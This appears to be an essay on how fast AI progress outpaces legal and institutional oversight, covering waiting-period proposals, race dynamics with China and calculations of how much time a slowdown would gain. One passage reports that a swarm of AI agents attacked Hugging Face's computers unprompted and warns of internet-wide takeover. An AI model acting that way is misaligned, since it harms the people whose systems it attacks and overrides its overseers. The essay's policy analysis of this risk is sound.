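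Sandberg gives a political example of the same problem. An empire can't hold a distant province if rebels can entrench themselves before the army arrives from the capital. Emperors could shorten the delay by giving local governors the power to act, but that may make it easier for the governors to break away.

Automatic controls involve a similar trade-off. Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when the market moves in certain ways. They react fast enough, but only to the kinds of events their designers described in advance, and Sandberg warns that they can create a false sense of security. Speed also discourages traders from checking information. In 2013, oil prices jumped after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the 1973 Yom Kippur War. A trader who stopped to find out what the tweet meant would have been too late, and once prices were moving, acting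 on the truth alone was no longer profitable.

The time available can also shrink when nothing has become faster. A nuclear missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, but only five between Islamabad and Delhi. Leaders in South Asia think as quickly as leaders elsewhere, but they would have about a sixth of the time to find out whether a launch was an accident.

### A century in ten years

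In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill imagine that everything discovered and invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived by 1935. In their scenario, the Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

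If every historical process had sped up equally, including the Kennedys' thinking, history would have taken the same course. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore give a second version in which technology keeps its real pace from 1925 to 2025, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This leaves people about a tenth of the usual time to think about each new technology. The two versions show that speeding up technology has much the same effect as slowing down the people who have to deal with it.

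The sleepy century doesn't exactly match the compressed decade. In the sleepy century people still grow old, so children who grew up with a technology eventually replace officials who did not, and Americans hold 25 presidential elections. In the compressed decade there are only two or three, and most of the people in charge at the end finished their education before it began. The sleepy century captures the loss of thinking time but leaves out the loss of generational turnover and elections, so it probably makes the problem look easier than it would be.

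The forecast behind the thought experiment also compares two growth rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort could grow about 25-fold a year, because AI becomes ten times as efficient to run and companies acquire 2.5 times as much computing power, while human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. They don't expect all technology to speed up equally. Mathematics and computer science could advance very quickly, but drug development and particle physics would still need slow or expensive experiments. A drug regulator might therefore have an easier time than an agency responsible for software.

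### Laws that take longer than models

Legal scholars call one of these mismatches the pacing problem. Gary Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies are developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often deadlocked, and regulations often become rigid. As a result, outdated rules govern some problems, and other problems lack any meaningful oversight.

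In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares lawmakers to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree. He thinks that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre.

The European Union's AI Act shows how much AI can change while legislators work on a single law. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, 171 weeks later. Models that take the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index have kept it for a median of seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about 24 times in 171 weeks. METR's time horizon would grow about 49-fold in the same period if it doubled every seven months.

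These ratios overstate the difficulty. A new leader may be only slightly better than the old one, and a well-written law doesn't need an amendment for every new model, just as a speed limit doesn't need one for every new car. It is better to compare the time it takes to make a law with the time between changes that require a different law. At least one such change happened while legislators were preparing the AI Act. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they added rules for general-purpose AI models, which the original proposal had not covered.

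Slow regulation can also delay things that people want. Amodei notes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he worries that AI will produce promising drugs faster than regulators can assess them. He wants more time to test AI models but less delay for the drugs that AI helps to discover. These wishes are consistent because he compares the speed of regulation with a growing danger in the first case and with the needs of patients in the second.

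### Faster responders and slow adoption

AI may also speed up the people who have to respond. If threats develop ten times as fast and defenders work five times as fast, the defenders' position worsens by a factor of two rather than ten. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others have built carelessly or used maliciously.

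Whether the two sides speed up equally depends on the steps each has to take. Suppose AI can find a security hole and write the repair in an hour rather than a week. A hospital that installs updates once a month would remain exposed for almost as long as before, and an attacker with the same AI wouldn't have to wait for the update. Sandberg expects that governments could speed up routine decisions that follow clear rules more easily than decisions that depend on social judgement. He also fears that officials would come to prefer the kinds of decisions that machines can make quickly. The result could be what he calls algocracy, government by opaque algorithms with little legitimacy.

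MacAskill and Moorhouse write that AI advisers could help significantly with harder decisions, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how fast those decisions are made. Some problems may also arrive before the advisers do. People may agree to share power only while nobody knows who will have most of it, so they can't put off every such agreement until better advice is available.

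The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish progress in AI methods from the adoption of AI across society, and argue that adoption moves only as fast as people, organisations and institutions can change. They compare AI to electric motors, from which factories gained little until owners had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. On this view, society mainly has to keep up with adoption, and it largely determines the speed of adoption itself.

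This is a good reason to expect gradual change in areas such as employment and medical practice. It is a much weaker reason to expect gradual change from AI systems that act without waiting for anyone to adopt them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and Hugging Face had not decided to adopt them. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

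### A rival's lag

Competitors measure speed by their lead over the next competitor. According to Sandberg, people have estimated that being one millisecond faster than everyone else in financial trading could be worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. A millisecond is far too short for any human decision, but it determines whose order arrives first.

Both sides of the debate about slowing AI down appeal to the American lead over China. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts America's computing power at about ten times China's. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a country with a tenth of the computing power would take about 18 months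 to reach the leader's present level.

The same article estimates that the concrete demands of AI safety advocates would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If this means losing 2 percent of its computing power, the leader would lose about five days of its 18-month lead. The calculation assumes that computing power determines who is ahead. A rival could also steal a model or learn from its answers, which would make the lead much shorter.

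When the whole field speeds up, a lead lasts less time. Suppose a company is six months behind the leader. If both double their speed, the company will reach the leader's present level in three months, even though the gap between their models today is the same. A leader that had planned to spend six months on safety tests now has only three before its rival catches up. If both halve their speed instead, the lead lasts a year. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* treats a longer American lead as a way to gain time for managing risks, but slowing the whole field would also gain time.

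No single company can easily slow the whole field. Sandberg cites a model in which several teams race to build a transformative AI and safety work slows each team. In this model, the race tends to produce an unsafe system, and the danger grows when the teams know more about one another's progress. A competitor's speed is the right comparison for a company that wants to win, but it doesn't show whether anyone will have time to make the winning system safe.

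### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well. He expected progress to "still seem fast" even with the slowdown, but wanted more safety work to be done before AI reached those levels.

Let D be the distance that capabilities still have to go before they become critical, c the speed at which they advance, and s the speed of safety research. Then

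safety work completed in time = s·D/c

Only the ratio of the speed of safety research (s) to the speed of capabilities progress (c) matters, so doubling s is as good as halving c. If the critical level is two years away and the safety work needs three, the researchers will finish in time if capabilities advance at two-thirds of their present speed or safety research becomes one and a half times as fast.

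The formula also shows why extra time can be useless. Amodei thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worried people. He compares studying them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Some safety research could not begin until capabilities had advanced, so delaying capabilities would have delayed that research too. He believes today's models offer plenty to study. Public debate has its own pace and would benefit from a delay however researchers used the extra time.

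In November, Amodei proposed a legally required waiting period before companies can use a much more capable model to improve future models. He suggested starting with 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would wait 14 days as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could lengthen over time. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

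The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay that the 14-day wait would produce. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, so the waits add up to 84 days. The table extends his calculation to the longer periods and shows how each would affect a generation that otherwise takes 180 or 30 days.

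| Waiting period | Time gained over six generations | A 180-day generation becomes | A 30-day generation becomes | Most generations possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 194 days | 44 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 360 days | 240 days | 90 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 540 days | 270 days | 120 days | 4 |

On Häggström's assumptions, the longer waits would gain 1 to 1.5 years, roughly the lower half of the range Amodei hopes for. The 14-day wait would gain less than three months, and it would take 26 generations for such waits to add up to a year.

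A fixed wait has a proportionally larger effect as self-improvement gets faster. A 14-day wait lengthens a 180-day generation by 8 percent and a 30-day generation by 47 percent. If AI could otherwise produce its successor in a day, the wait would make each generation 15 times as long. Like the slow steps in chip production, the wait sets a minimum generation time, so it would limit an extreme acceleration more than it would slow progress at its present pace.

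The gains in the table are also upper estimates, because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the wait. A company could keep working with its older models and acquiring chips, then advance faster when the wait is over. On the other hand, Anthropic's rule covers only research to improve capabilities. Anthropic can use the new model for safety research from the first day, so s would rise while c falls.

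Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether. He compares Amodei to someone driving at 90 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. A driver is safe only if the car can stop within the distance they can see, and in Häggström's fog they can hardly see a hand in front of them, so no speed is safe. Amodei evidently believes that developers can see further, since he proposes to let tests and outside evaluators decide when it is safe to continue. They disagree largely about how much warning there would be. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also consider a slowdown insufficient and have proposed a law against AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

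Other critics object that a slowdown would help rivals. Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the idea because "whoever wins AI wins", while China's *Global Times* called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Amodei shares part of the concern. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to combine any slowdown with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft. He also rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

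In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down. An 18-month lead would cover several waits of 60 to 90 days, but the six 90-day waits in Häggström's example would use up nearly all of it unless China slowed down too. Thezvi also points out that outside evaluators are not getting all the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised. This weakens any agreement to slow down, because a company is less likely to wait if it can't verify that its competitors are waiting.

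Delay can also cause harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and for patients like him, the speed of medical progress matters relative to the course of the illness. Sandberg, following Bostrom, separates the risk of remaining in a dangerous situation from the risk of changing it. The risk of nuclear war, for example, adds up for as long as the threat lasts, whereas people can reduce the risk of a dangerous transition by taking longer to prepare. Suppose that advanced AI could remove dangers that carry a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe each year. Waiting two years would then add about 0.4 percentage points of risk. Judged by the risk of catastrophe alone, the delay would be worthwhile if two years of safety research lowered the risk from AI itself from, say, 5 percent to 4, but not if the research lowered it only to 4.8.
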